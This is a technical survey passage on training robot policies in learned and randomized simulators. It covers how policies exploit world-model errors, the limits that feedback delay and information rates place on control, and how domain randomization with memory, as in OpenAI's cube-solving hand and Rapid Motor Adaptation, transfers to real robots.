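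Agents can also exploit errors in simulators learned from data, known as world models. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent in a world model of the computer game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some runs. It could also make a fireball vanish while it was still forming, but neither trick works in the real game.

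*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. Singh trained new versions of the network on 200 seconds of walking recordings released by its developers, then trained policies inside these versions. The policies fell in at most 0.2 percent of runs in the learned simulators, but in all 80 runs in a conventional physics simulation. The recordings contained no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. The policies had also moved into states far from anything in the recordings.

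Making a network more accurate over short periods did not solve the problem. Singh fine-tuned the developers' own network on data from the physics simulation and tested 18 versions. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. The original produced policies that walked, if unsteadily, but 13 of the 18 more accurate versions produced policies that failed. Singh learned more by taking a policy already known to walk, running it in each simulator, and measuring how well it followed its commands. This test ranked the simulators in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, but a team building its first simulator may not have a working policy to use.

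Singh, an independent researcher, trained everything on a 2017 laptop and used a physics simulation in place of the real robot. The work shows that a policy can exploit a learned simulator that looks accurate, but it does not show how often this happens with larger models and more data.

World models that generate video for robot arms often show a successful grasp where the real gripper would have missed. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested this with 240 sequences of actions from four policies, using a conventional simulator to determine what should have happened. The baseline world model overestimated the success of the weakest policies most. According to the line fitted to its results, a policy that always failed would appear to succeed about 9 percent of the time. The corrected model reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. In *Persistent Robot World Models*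 (2026), two world models both made tasks easier than they were on a real robot, although each policy had only five real runs per task. The video model in the Gemini Robotics tests underestimated success instead.

A policy trained in a model that shows false successes is rewarded for them, so training reinforces the actions that produced them. *WoVR* (2026) and *HaWMPO* (2026) describe this problem in policies that control robots from images and instructions.

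In *PlayWorld* (2026), a world model's predicted success rates for a varied set of policies had a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates, based on 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy. But scoring a finished policy demands less of a world model than training a new one does, because training steers the policy toward the model's errors. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore recommends testing whether a policy can exploit a world model, as well as whether the model's video looks right and its policy rankings match reality.

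### Stopping the simulation early

One remedy that follows from the bounds is to stop each simulated run before the errors can add up. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) analyses a method that starts from a state recorded on the real system, runs the learned model for a few steps under the new policy, then restarts from another recorded state. If the model misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step, the total misplaced is at most 2.5 percent after five steps, compared with at most 63 percent after 200. Most methods of this kind use between 1 and 20 steps, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025).

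A short simulated run reveals little about long-term consequences. On a robot that acts fifty times a second, five steps last a tenth of a second, which may be too short to show that the robot is about to fall. The algorithm has to estimate the return after the run ends, usually with a second neural network that predicts the value of the last simulated state. With γ = 0.99, this estimate is multiplied by about 0.95 after five steps, so nearly all of the predicted return may depend on it.

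Some states appear only at the end of the short runs. The algorithm uses the second network's estimates for these states but never trains that network on what follows them, so the estimates can be much too high, and the policy then learns to head for those states. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* argues for longer runs for this reason. The weight on the final estimate falls to 37 percent after 100 steps and to less than 1 percent after 500. However, longer runs also give the model's errors more time to grow. A possible compromise is to vary the length, as in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), which stops each run while the model's uncertainty is still low.

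Longer runs are also less risky if the model is trained to make them. The Robotic World Model was trained to predict eight steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, rather than one step ahead from recorded states. Singh compared the two methods on ten recordings, holding each one out of training in turn. After 368 steps, the eight-step method was more accurate on all ten, although the one-step method was more accurate at predicting the next step.

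### Penalising uncertainty

Another remedy is to penalise the policy for entering states where the model is likely to be wrong. To find such states, researchers often train several networks on the same data. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce. The algorithm then replaces the reward r with r − λu, where u measures how much the predictions differ and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *HaWMPO* applies a similar idea to video models by penalising segments with severe errors. Researchers also add such penalties to predictions of harm. Dann and colleagues instead train the simulator against policies that search for its errors.

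Choosing λ is difficult. If it is too small, the policy still exploits the model, and if it is too large, the policy avoids anything unfamiliar, including actions that would have worked better than those in the data. The disagreement gives limited guidance because it can be better at showing where the errors are than how large they are. In Singh's audit, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error over 100 steps, but the true outcome fell within one predicted standard deviation only 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a well-calibrated estimate.

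Singh also found that when the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, the policy learned to end each run as soon as possible. This happened in a simulator trained on 6 million steps of physics data, where the average simulated run shrank from 228 steps to one over 2,000 updates. Singh attributes part of the failure to mistakes in how that simulator was built, but ending runs early made sense given the reward, because each further step would have lowered the total.

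## Why unpredictable environments call for timely feedback

Short simulated runs and penalties for uncertainty both keep an agent from relying on predictions that are probably wrong. On the real system, the agent can also observe what happened and correct for it. Engineers call this feedback. The agent chooses each action based on the latest observation instead of following a plan fixed in advance.

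A less predictable environment sometimes, but not always, requires an agent to respond faster and adapt more. A quick response matters when small errors grow, but if errors shrink by themselves, a slow response does little harm, however random the environment is. Adaptation matters when the agent doesn't know the dynamics, and an environment can be very random even if the agent knows its dynamics exactly.

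### How far ahead an agent can predict

In a chaotic system, an initial error grows by a factor of about e^(λt) in time t, where λ, the largest Lyapunov exponent, is the average growth rate. A forecast stays useful until its error reaches the largest size the user can accept, which gives the prediction horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(acceptable error / initial error)

Suppose a robot has to catch the end of a chain that swings chaotically, with λ equal to 1 per second. If the robot measures the position to within a millimetre and can miss by up to ten centimetres, it can predict about 4.6 seconds ahead. A sensor a thousand times finer adds only 6.9 seconds, because ln(1,000) is 6.9. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* notes that λ largely determines the prediction horizon, since the horizon depends only logarithmically on the two errors. *How Far Can We Trust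 Chaos?* (2025) puts the conventional limit for meaningful predictions at two or three times 1/λ, by which time an error has grown 7- to 20-fold.

A better forecasting model can approach this limit but can't extend it. *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026) therefore recommends the horizon as a reference point for any paper that claims to forecast electricity demand or renewable output more accurately. But λ is difficult to estimate from data. The survey cites a value for a rooftop solar panel so close to zero that the panel's output would be predictable almost indefinitely. It questions this estimate because most of the variation came from the regular cycle of sunlight, not from chaos.

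The formula is also too simple for most real systems. *Predictability* notes that the growth rate fluctuates over time, and that λ describes infinitely small errors, while real errors have some size. In weather, small errors grow faster than large ones, and *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) shows that this can make the horizon strictly finite. Suppose an error takes four days to grow from a tenth of the acceptable size to the full size, two days from a hundredth to a tenth, one day from a thousandth to a hundredth, and so on, with the time halving at each step. The total is 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 days, so even a nearly perfect measurement gives no more than eight days of useful forecast.

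The horizon limits how far ahead an agent can plan, but the agent can stay in control for longer because each new observation replaces the old forecast error with a new measurement error. A robot that can't predict its own motion for five seconds can still walk all day if it checks its sensors fifty times a second.

### What a delay costs

A system whose state is a single number shows when late feedback does harm. Let x be how far the system is from where it should be, and let the next value be:

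x′ = ax + u + w

The factor a determines whether an existing deviation grows or shrinks. The agent chooses the correction u, and w is an unpredictable disturbance between −1 and 1. For now, the agent knows a and can make u any size.

If the agent sees x immediately, it can choose u = −ax. This cancels everything except the new disturbance, so the deviation never exceeds 1. Now suppose that the latest observation is d steps old. The agent can calculate the effect of its own corrections since then, but it doesn't know the d disturbances that have struck in the meantime or the one about to strike. The newest disturbance contributes at most 1 to the next deviation, the one before it at most a, and so on, so the deviation can reach:

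1 + a + a² + … + aᵈ

No controller can guarantee less. The d + 1 unseen disturbances might all push up or all push down, and the agent will act the same way in both cases because it has seen the same things. The two outcomes lie twice this sum apart, so at least one of them is that far from zero. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) proves a more general version of the result. The table gives the smallest deviation that an agent can guarantee:

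| Age of the observation (steps) | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 6 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 11 | 32.2 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 21 | 225 |

With a = 0.8, the deviation never exceeds 5 even if the agent does nothing, because old disturbances die away, as an overheated room cools by itself. With a = 1.2, old disturbances grow, as a robot's lean does when it topples, so a long delay lets the deviation become very large. The disturbances are equally random in all three columns, so fast feedback is needed because errors grow, not because the disturbances are random.

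In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019), Nakahira, Liu and colleagues tested the case a = 1 on people. Volunteers used a steering wheel to follow a winding trail on a screen while the researchers delayed the signal, made the steering coarser, or did both. The error with both handicaps was roughly the sum of the errors from each alone, as the model predicts, though this part had only four participants. *WheelCon* (2018), which describes a steering game for such experiments, gives the best strategy when a = 1, which is to cancel each disturbance as soon as it becomes visible.

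Balancing a stick on the palm shows that an environment can require quick feedback even when its physics is simple and well known. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) shows that when a person watches the top of the stick, balancing amplifies errors in seeing its position by a factor of at least e^(τp) in the worst case, where τ is the delay between seeing and moving and p is the rate at which a small lean grows. With a typical delay of 0.3 seconds, this minimum is about 2.6 for a light stick 1.5 metres long and 6.5 for one a quarter of that length. Short sticks are harder to balance because they fall faster, and no amount of skill can lower this minimum for a given delay.

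### How much information feedback must carry

Feedback has to be informative as well as prompt. If an agent knows x to within one centimetre and a = 1.2, that uncertainty grows to 1.2 centimetres after one step, even without any disturbance. Each observation has to shrink the uncertainty by a factor of 1.2 to stop it from growing, which takes log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26, bits of information.

The data-rate theorem extends this to systems whose state consists of many numbers. The information per step must be at least the sum of log₂ |a| over all the directions in which errors grow. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes versions for noisy and nonlinear systems. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a strategy that stabilises a system with a finite number of bits per step, even when the growth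 factor is random at every step.

The classical theorem assumes that sensors measure the state perfectly and that information is lost only on the way to the controller. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to imperfect sensors. If the readings contain too little information about the growing directions, no estimator or controller can keep the error bounded. Meeting the minimum isn't always enough, and the paper's guarantee of success requires some extra information when the remaining uncertainty doesn't follow a bell curve.

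At fifty steps a second, the example with a = 1.2 needs only 13 bits a second, far less than a camera supplies. Delay is usually the more serious constraint. According to the formula in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, sending the agent's corrections at R bits a step with a delay of d steps adds aᵈ⁺¹ / (2ᴿ − a) to the smallest deviation the agent can guarantee. With a five-step delay, that deviation is at least 9.9, however many bits are sent. Sending one bit a step raises it to 13.7, while sending eight bits a step adds only about 0.01 to the minimum.

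### State, dynamics and weights

An agent can respond to a surprise by reacting to the new state, working out how the dynamics have changed, or updating the weights of its policy. These responses work at different speeds.

When a gust pushes a drone sideways, only the drone's state changes, and it needs feedback to correct it. When the drone picks up a parcel, its dynamics change too, because the same motor command now produces less upward acceleration. The drone can infer the extra weight from how it responded to its last few commands, and a network with fixed weights can do this if it was trained on many different loads. If part of a propeller breaks off and training included nothing similar, the drone may fail to infer the change and may have to update its weights. Researchers disagree about how often an agent should do this after deployment.

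Randomness alone doesn't require learning. In a Markov decision process, the best policy can be a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state, however random the transitions are. In the example above, an agent that knows a = 1.2 and has up-to-date observations can use u = −1.2x forever. Changing this rule after every large disturbance would only fit the policy to noise.

When the agent doesn't know a, it can estimate a from a single step as (x′ − u)/x, but the unknown disturbance can make the estimate wrong by as much as 1/|x|. The error is at most 0.1 when x is 10, but it can reach 1 when x is 1, making the estimate nearly worthless. Good control keeps x small, which makes it harder to estimate a, so the agent has to combine evidence from many steps.

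Inference is therefore too slow to replace feedback. A robot that steps on ice has to catch its balance before it has enough evidence to conclude the whole floor is icy. Human eye movements also rely on both fast and slow control. Nakahira and colleagues describe a reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves, with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. Visual tracking is more accurate but takes about 100 milliseconds. The brain also adjusts the strength of the reflex over a longer period, for instance when a person gets new glasses.

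### Thinking while the world moves

In most reinforcement learning experiments, the environment pauses until the agent has chosen an action. Real environments keep running while the agent computes, as did the game in the full Breakout test by Zhou and colleagues, so computation time adds to the delay.

Slow computation was an obstacle for early attempts to learn on real robots. Methods that learned a model and planned with it needed little experience but a lot of computing time. One paused to compute for ten minutes after every 2.5 seconds of movement. Hester, Quinlan and Stone (2012), in *RTMBA*, divided the work among three parallel processes. One updates the model, another plans with the latest version, and the third immediately returns the best action found so far. This design became part of a learning algorithm called TEXPLORE.

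They first tested it on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The simulator paused until the agent chose each action, so slow methods were not penalized. A conventional method that updated its model and computed an exact plan before each action took 1,541 seconds to finish its first attempt. Approximate planning reduced this to 142 seconds, and the parallel design reduced it to less than 20. Because the parallel agent acted before its computations had finished, it earned significantly less reward than the conventional agents over the first five attempts at 25 and 100 actions a second. At 10 actions a second, it did about as well as the conventional agent that also planned approximately.

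Simpler methods that learn without a model took even less computing time, but one of them needed about 22,000 attempts to reach the best policy, compared with tens for the parallel agent. That many attempts would be impractical on a real car.

Hester and colleagues then used the parallel agent to control the pedals of a full-sized car twenty times a second. In all five trials, it learned to accelerate from 2 to 5 metres per second in less than two minutes of driving. The task was simple, since the agent controlled only the speed, but the car did not have to stop while the agent learned.

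### Delay in large robot policies

Robot policies have since become far larger, which has made computing time a problem again. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and each run typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Such models usually produce a chunk of future actions at once. The robot can either finish its chunk and then wait for the next one (synchronous execution) or keep moving through the old chunk while the model computes a new one (asynchronous execution).

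Asynchronous execution avoids the pauses, but the delay remains. In an example from *JEPA-Tuner* (2026), the model starts computing from an observation at step 5 and takes four steps to finish. The robot carries out steps 5 to 8 from the old chunk and steps 9 to 16 from the new one, so its action at step 16 relies on an observation eleven steps old. Suppose a cup starts to slide just after the observation at step 5. If the cycle repeats every eight steps, the slide first appears in the observation at step 13, and the robot doesn't respond until step 17.

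The delay depends heavily on the hardware. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) estimates that the delay for a policy called π0 ranges from 3 milliseconds on a data-centre processor connected directly to the robot to 273 milliseconds on a remote server reached over a slow connection. At fifty actions a second, the longest delay puts the robot 13 steps behind. A small computer on the robot takes 53 milliseconds, or two steps.

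Agouzoul then compared several remedies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, using a smaller model called SmolVLA. Each success rate below is approximate and comes from 400 runs.

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to each new chunk when it is ready | 61% | 10–12% |
| Adjust each new chunk to fit the actions already under way | 75% | 20% |
| Train the policy with simulated delays of up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
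| Correct every action using the latest observation | 70% | 58% |

A delay of 20 steps is realistic. SmolVLA took about 405 milliseconds per chunk on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, which is about 20 steps at 50 actions a second. Adjusting each chunk at run time gave the best results when there was no delay, but it added another 64.5 milliseconds of computation.

The most robust method in the table adds a small network that runs at every step and corrects the large model's outdated action. It also did best in Kinetix, a set of two-dimensional physics tasks. With a delay of 8 steps and chunks of 16 actions, it solved more than 90 percent of the tasks, compared with less than 40 percent for simply switching chunks. Part of its advantage comes from the test, which gave the small network current observations with no delay. A real robot would need an onboard computer fast enough to run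 that network. But the result fits the theory, because this method restores feedback within each chunk.

Another remedy is to predict what will have happened by the time the robot acts. VLASH calculates the robot's future position from the actions already under way. On LIBERO, the versions trained for long delays succeeded about 55 percent of the time with a 20-step delay. However, the method was given the robot's true future positions in this test, so Agouzoul treats the results as an upper bound. *FutureRTC* (2026) also predicts the future observation. Like the controller with outdated observations, such a method can account for the robot's own actions, but it can't predict a disturbance that has left no trace in the data.

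The length of the delay may be uncertain. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) reports that it fluctuates with network traffic, processor scheduling and the queue of waiting commands. *React When You Need To* (2026) reports that most asynchronous methods call the large model continuously or at a fixed rate, and proposes calling it in response to events instead.

Several recent designs let a robot adjust its movements without waiting for slower visual processing. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) runs a slow module that interprets the scene alongside a fast one that replans the movement at every control step. *RAVEL* (2026) keeps refining the next actions while the slower visual part of the model updates. The robot can then respond quickly to changes that the fast part can detect, such as changes in its own position, but it may still be slow to notice that someone has moved a cup.

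### When a crude model is enough

If feedback can correct errors, the simulator used for training may not need to be very accurate. In *Reticulating Splines*, notes for a graduate seminar on feedback and learning, Benjamin Recht writes that a simple model should work if the agent can act quickly enough and has enough control authority, meaning power to change the state. But he argues that nobody can say in general how much is enough, so engineers have to try things out.

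In the one-number system, timely feedback limits the harm from a modelling error. Suppose the agent believes that a is 1 when it is really 1.2. With up-to-date observations, it chooses u = −x, which leaves a fifth of the old deviation in place at each step. The deviation then never exceeds 1.25, only slightly worse than the limit of 1 with a perfect model. With observations five steps old, the agent has to use its model to estimate the current state, and it underestimates how much the old deviation has grown. Its corrections are then too small, and the deviation grows without limit.

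Delay also increases the control authority the agent needs in this system. By the time a correction takes effect, the disturbance it has to cancel has grown by a factor of aᵈ⁺¹. With a = 1.2 and a perfect model, the agent must be able to push 1.2 times as hard as the largest disturbance if there is no delay, 3 times as hard with a five-step delay, and 7.4 times as hard with a ten-step delay. If it can't, a run of disturbances in one direction can push the state permanently beyond its control. Calculating these limits requires exact values for the growth factor, the delay and the largest disturbance, which engineers rarely have for a real robot.

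Recht describes an autonomous driving paper, presented by a student in his seminar, in which a simple, inaccurate model of a car's motion worked as well as a more detailed one. The simple model also used a low sampling rate, so fast feedback can't be the whole explanation. The car's errors may have grown slowly enough that infrequent corrections were enough.

He also warns that two systems can behave almost identically when tested without feedback but very differently once a controller responds to them. For example, a motor with a few time steps of extra delay may look normal when it follows slow, preplanned commands but make a balancing robot fall. A model therefore has to be, in his words, "perfect in exactly the right places", and engineers usually can't tell in advance where those are. Researchers in robust control, who design for worst-case errors, add that an engineer who considers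 each error separately may judge a system stable even though a combination of errors would make it fail.

### Where reacting is not enough

Feedback helps only while an error can still be corrected. If a robot drops a glass, seeing it fall doesn't help much, and if it walks off a ledge, no later action can undo the step. Recht's advice to try things out also assumes the system will survive the failures.

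Evidence of harm can also arrive too late. A policy that makes a robot run faster by overheating its motors may earn more reward for months before the first motor fails. Observations arrive fifty times a second during that time, but none of them shows the damage. The designers need to predict the damage from temperature readings or limit the temperature in advance.

Weak actuators cause a similar problem. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 56 metres to stop, plus 3 metres for each tenth of a second before it starts to brake. If a deer steps out 40 metres ahead, even instant braking can't prevent a collision. To avoid one, the driver would need to see the deer while it was still beside the road or be driving more slowly, since the braking distance at half the speed is only 14 metres.

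In the steering model of Nakahira and colleagues, seeing a bend early enough eliminates the part of the rider's error caused by delay. The remaining error depends on how much information the rider gets about the trail, so a slow but accurate response is best. Bumps that the rider can't see in advance still require a fast response.

Robots can benefit from combining planning with fast feedback. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* describes an experiment in which a four-legged ANYmal robot crossed stepping stones. When both its planner and its fast controller enforced the rule that each foot must land on a stone, it never missed in 140 steps. It failed five times when only the fast controller enforced the rule, and six times when only the planner did.

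To act with foresight, an agent must predict as far ahead as its response takes, but no further. The car at 30 metres per second takes 3.75 seconds to stop once the brakes engage. If a child is playing beside the road and the driver can't predict what the child will do more than two seconds ahead, faster reflexes won't make that speed safe. Slowing to 15 metres per second cuts the braking time to about 1.9 seconds.

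## Training across many simulated variants and inferring the real one while acting

Feedback can correct for a slightly wrong model, but engineers seldom know how wrong their model is. They often use domain randomization, which means training one policy in many variants of the simulator that differ in properties such as friction, mass and motor strength. A policy that works in all the variants may also work on the real system. Using it there without further training is known as zero-shot transfer.

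Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the method for images. They trained a network on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures, and it then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that with enough variety in training, the network might handle the real world as one more variation. Other researchers soon varied the dynamics in the same way.

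### Average return and worst-case return

Engineers first choose which parameters to vary and a range for each. At the start of each practice run, called an episode, the program draws a value for every parameter and sets up the simulator accordingly. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), for example, delays each command to a humanoid's motors by 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 milliseconds. It also adds random errors of about two degrees to the measured joint angles. The learning algorithm then adjusts a single policy to raise its average return over all the episodes:

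maximise over π: E[ J_ξ(π) ], with ξ drawn from μ

Here ξ is one set of parameter values, μ is the distribution from which the program draws them, and J_ξ(π) is the expected return of policy π in that variant. The robust objective instead maximises the return in the worst variant:

maximise over π: min over ξ of J_ξ(π)

The two objectives can favour different policies. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a floor that is dry in 90 percent of the training episodes and icy in the rest:

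| Policy | Return on dry floor | Return on ice | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 100 | 30 | 93 | 30 |
| Walk slowly | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Domain randomization favors running, while the robust objective favors slow walking. Domain randomization uses the average return, which depends on how often each variant appears, so slow walking would have the higher average if more than 57 percent of the episodes had ice. The robust objective ignores these frequencies. That helps when nobody knows how common ice is, but the objective becomes useless if the ranges include even one floor so slippery that every policy earns 0, because all policies then have the same worst case.

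One remedy is to measure how far each policy falls short of the best policy for each variant. Running falls short by at most 30 points and slow walking by at most 40, so minimising the largest shortfall favours running.

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this version of the worst case to compare methods on linear systems, which are like the one-number system in the previous section except that their state can consist of many numbers. An engineer estimates the parameters from experiments and calculates how uncertain the estimates are. They can then treat the estimates as exact, minimise the average cost over the plausible values, or minimise the largest shortfall over those values.

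With many experiments, the first two methods approach the lowest possible cost as fast as any method can. The proven bound for the worst-case method is looser, but it can hold after fewer experiments because the method can stabilise a system that the engineer has measured only roughly. Numerical experiments suggest that randomization falls between the other two in the number of experiments it needs, though the paper doesn't prove this.

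Average performance is also easier to optimize, since ordinary reinforcement learning can do it. For linear systems, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues show in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) that repeated small improvements lead to the controller with the best average performance across the sampled variants, if the variants don't differ too much.

### What memory adds

If the robot's sensors can't distinguish ice from a dry floor, a policy that responds only to the latest observation has to start across both in the same way. A policy with memory can take a few careful steps, compare the robot's movements with its commands, and then run if the floor is dry or walk slowly if it is icy. If the test lowers the return by two points, this policy's returns are 98 on the dry floor and 58 on ice, for an average of 94. This average is higher than that of either policy in the table,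 and each return is within two points of the best for that floor. The policy's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the contents of its memory change.

Sometimes no single compromise works for every variant. Suppose the one-number system is x′ = 1.2x + bu + w, where b is either 1 or −1 because the motor may be wired backwards. The rule u = −kx keeps the deviation bounded for b = 1 if k is between 0.2 and 2.2, but for b = −1 it requires a k between −2.2 and −0.2. A policy with memory can push once with u = 3, which outweighs any disturbance w between −1 and 1, and then choose k based on which way the push moved x.

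In that example, the policy has to switch rules after the first push. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) shows that memory can help even without switching. It describes sets of systems that no fixed linear response to the current state can stabilise, but a fixed linear response to several recent observations can.

### OpenAI's robot hand

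A policy can learn to make this kind of inference during training, without a separate program for it. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a policy to turn the cube's faces with a five-fingered robot hand. Existing software worked out the sequence of moves, so the policy only had to carry them out. The policy's network contained an LSTM, which serves as memory by carrying a set of numbers from one time step to the next. Over several months, the policy practised for about 13,000 years of simulated time.

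The team had previously spent months tuning the randomization ranges by hand, so they automated the task. Training begins in one simulator calibrated to the real hand. Occasionally, the algorithm sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, draws the others as usual, and records how well the policy performs. Once it has enough results for that edge, it moves the edge outward if the average score is high and inward if it is low. The ranges therefore widen as the policy improves. On a simpler task, turning a block in the hand, the policy learned much faster this way than when trained from scratch with wide ranges.

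The table gives the average number of consecutive successes on the block task, out of a maximum of 50. The simulated scores come from 500 trials per policy and the real ones from ten.

| Ranges and training | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Widened automatically, less than a day | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Widened automatically, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Widened automatically, longest and largest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

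The two policies trained for 14 days used the same network and the same amount of computing. They scored almost equally in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges scored about five times as high on the real hand. The last policy had both wider ranges and much more training, so the ranges may not explain all of its advantage.

For the Rubik's cube, the hand had to complete 43 moves in a row, equivalent to solving an unusually difficult scramble. The best policy averaged 26.8 moves and completed all 43 in two of ten trials, using a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face. When cameras supplied the angles instead, the average fell to 12.8 moves and the hand never completed all 43.

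Akkaya and colleagues also looked for evidence that the policy was inferring the dynamics. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at about 4 seconds. Part of the delay came from the cube's random starting position. But when the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through a trial, the next flip also took longer than usual, even though the cube and hand had not changed.

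They then trained a small network to predict physical properties from the memory's contents. At the start of a trial, its predictions were little better than chance. Within about ten seconds, it classified the cube as larger or smaller than average with more than 80 percent accuracy. Its accuracy for the mass of the Rubik's cube was only 50 to 60 percent, perhaps because mass has less effect on how the hand should turn the faces.

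### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) made the inference a separate step in their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA). They used it on the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms.

The first stage of training uses 17 numbers that only the simulator can provide. They describe the load's mass and position, the strength of each of the twelve motors, the friction, and the height of the ground. One network compresses these into eight numbers. The policy receives those eight numbers, the robot's current state and its own previous action, and reinforcement learning trains both networks together. This stage takes about a day on a desktop computer.

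The real robot can't measure most of the 17 numbers, so the second stage trains another network, the adaptation module, to estimate the eight compressed numbers from the last half second of states and actions. The drone in the previous section could infer the weight of its parcel in much the same way. Because the simulator supplies the correct values, the module can be trained by supervised learning, which reduces the squared error of its estimates.

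During this stage, the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates. These estimates are poor at first, so the data include stumbles and recoveries. If the robot used the correct values instead, it would walk smoothly and the module would never learn what to infer after a mistake.

On the real robot, the policy acts 100 times a second and the module updates its estimate 10 times a second. Both networks keep their weights fixed.

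Researchers call this approach teacher-student training because a network that lacks some information learns from one that has it. In some versions, the student copies the teacher's actions instead of estimating hidden numbers. *Booster Gym* (2025) lists both teacher-student training and Rapid Motor Adaptation among the methods used for humanoid robots.

Kumar and colleagues compared several policies in simulation, with parameter ranges slightly wider than in training. The parameters changed about once a second. Each success rate is the average over three training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

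| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization without inference | 62.4% |
| Estimate the physical parameters themselves | 56.5% |
| Estimate the eight compressed numbers | 73.5% |
| Receive the correct eight numbers | 76.2% |

Estimating the physical parameters themselves worked worse than estimating nothing. A heavier body and weaker motors, for example, can have similar effects on the robot's movements, which makes them hard to tell apart. If they also call for similar actions, the compressed numbers don't have to distinguish them.

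Although training had included neither soft ground nor stairs, the real robot crossed a memory-foam mattress in all five trials and descended steps on a hiking trail in 70 percent of trials. It also stepped down 15 centimetres in four out of five trials and crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic on its feet, in 90 percent of runs.

The robot did much worse with the adaptation module switched off, but this comparison exaggerates the module's value because the policy had learned to rely on it. The policy trained by randomization alone did 11 points worse in simulation, but Kumar and colleagues did not test it on the real A1 because they wanted to avoid damaging the robot.

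Teacher-student training has a weakness when the agent must take special actions, such as testing the floor, to find out about the dynamics. The teacher is given the dynamics and gains nothing from these tests, so a student that copies it doesn't learn to perform them. This matters little for walking, since every step provides evidence about the dynamics anyway. OpenAI's robot hand had no such teacher and was trained directly to increase its returns, so it could in principle learn to take actions that revealed the dynamics.

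### When randomization provably transfers

Chen, Hu and colleagues analyse this kind of inference mathematically in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They measure a policy's loss, which is how much less reward it gets on the real system than the best possible policy for that system would. This loss differs from the performance gap.

The analysis makes three main assumptions. The first is that the real system is one of the variants. The second is that training finds the policy with the highest average return among all policies with memory. The third is that in every variant, the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, so it can recover from any mistake.

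For the first part of the proof, suppose there are M equally common variants and some policy loses at most C in each. Its average loss is then at most C. The policy with the highest average return has the lowest average loss, so its average loss is also at most C. Its losses across the M variants therefore add up to at most MC, and since losses are never negative, its loss in any single variant is at most MC.

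When variants have unequal frequencies, the most the best average policy can lose on a variant is C divided by that variant's frequency. In the delivery robot example, the policy that tests the floor first loses two points on either surface. Ice makes up a tenth of training, so the best average policy can lose at most 2/0.1 = 20 points on ice. Always running loses 30 points there, so it can't be the best average policy.

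The second part of the proof constructs a policy with a small C. If every pair of variants differs clearly in at least one situation, the policy can visit those situations and take the actions that distinguish the variants until only one fits the results. It then follows the best policy for that variant. The total loss grows roughly as a power of log H, where H is the number of steps.

If some variants are almost identical, the agent may never be able to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues prove a weaker bound for this case, up to a constant factor:

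loss ≤ D √(M³ H log(MH))

If the task becomes 100 times longer, this bound grows about tenfold, so the loss per step falls to about a tenth. No method can improve on the square-root growth in general. Without memory, the policy can't identify the variant, and its loss may keep growing in proportion to H.

The bound is far too loose to predict how well a real robot will perform. With D = 100 steps, M = 10 variants and a constant factor of 1, it exceeds the highest possible return until the robot has acted for about 215 million steps, or 50 days at 50 steps a second. The theory helps explain why memory matters, but an engineer can't use it to choose the ranges.

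For continuous ranges, the proof replaces 1/M with the probability that training draws a variant close to the real one, meaning that the policy earns nearly the same return in both. Widening the ranges lowers this probability and weakens the guarantee. For example, doubling the ranges of ten parameters makes close variants 1,024 times rarer if the real values still lie inside the ranges.

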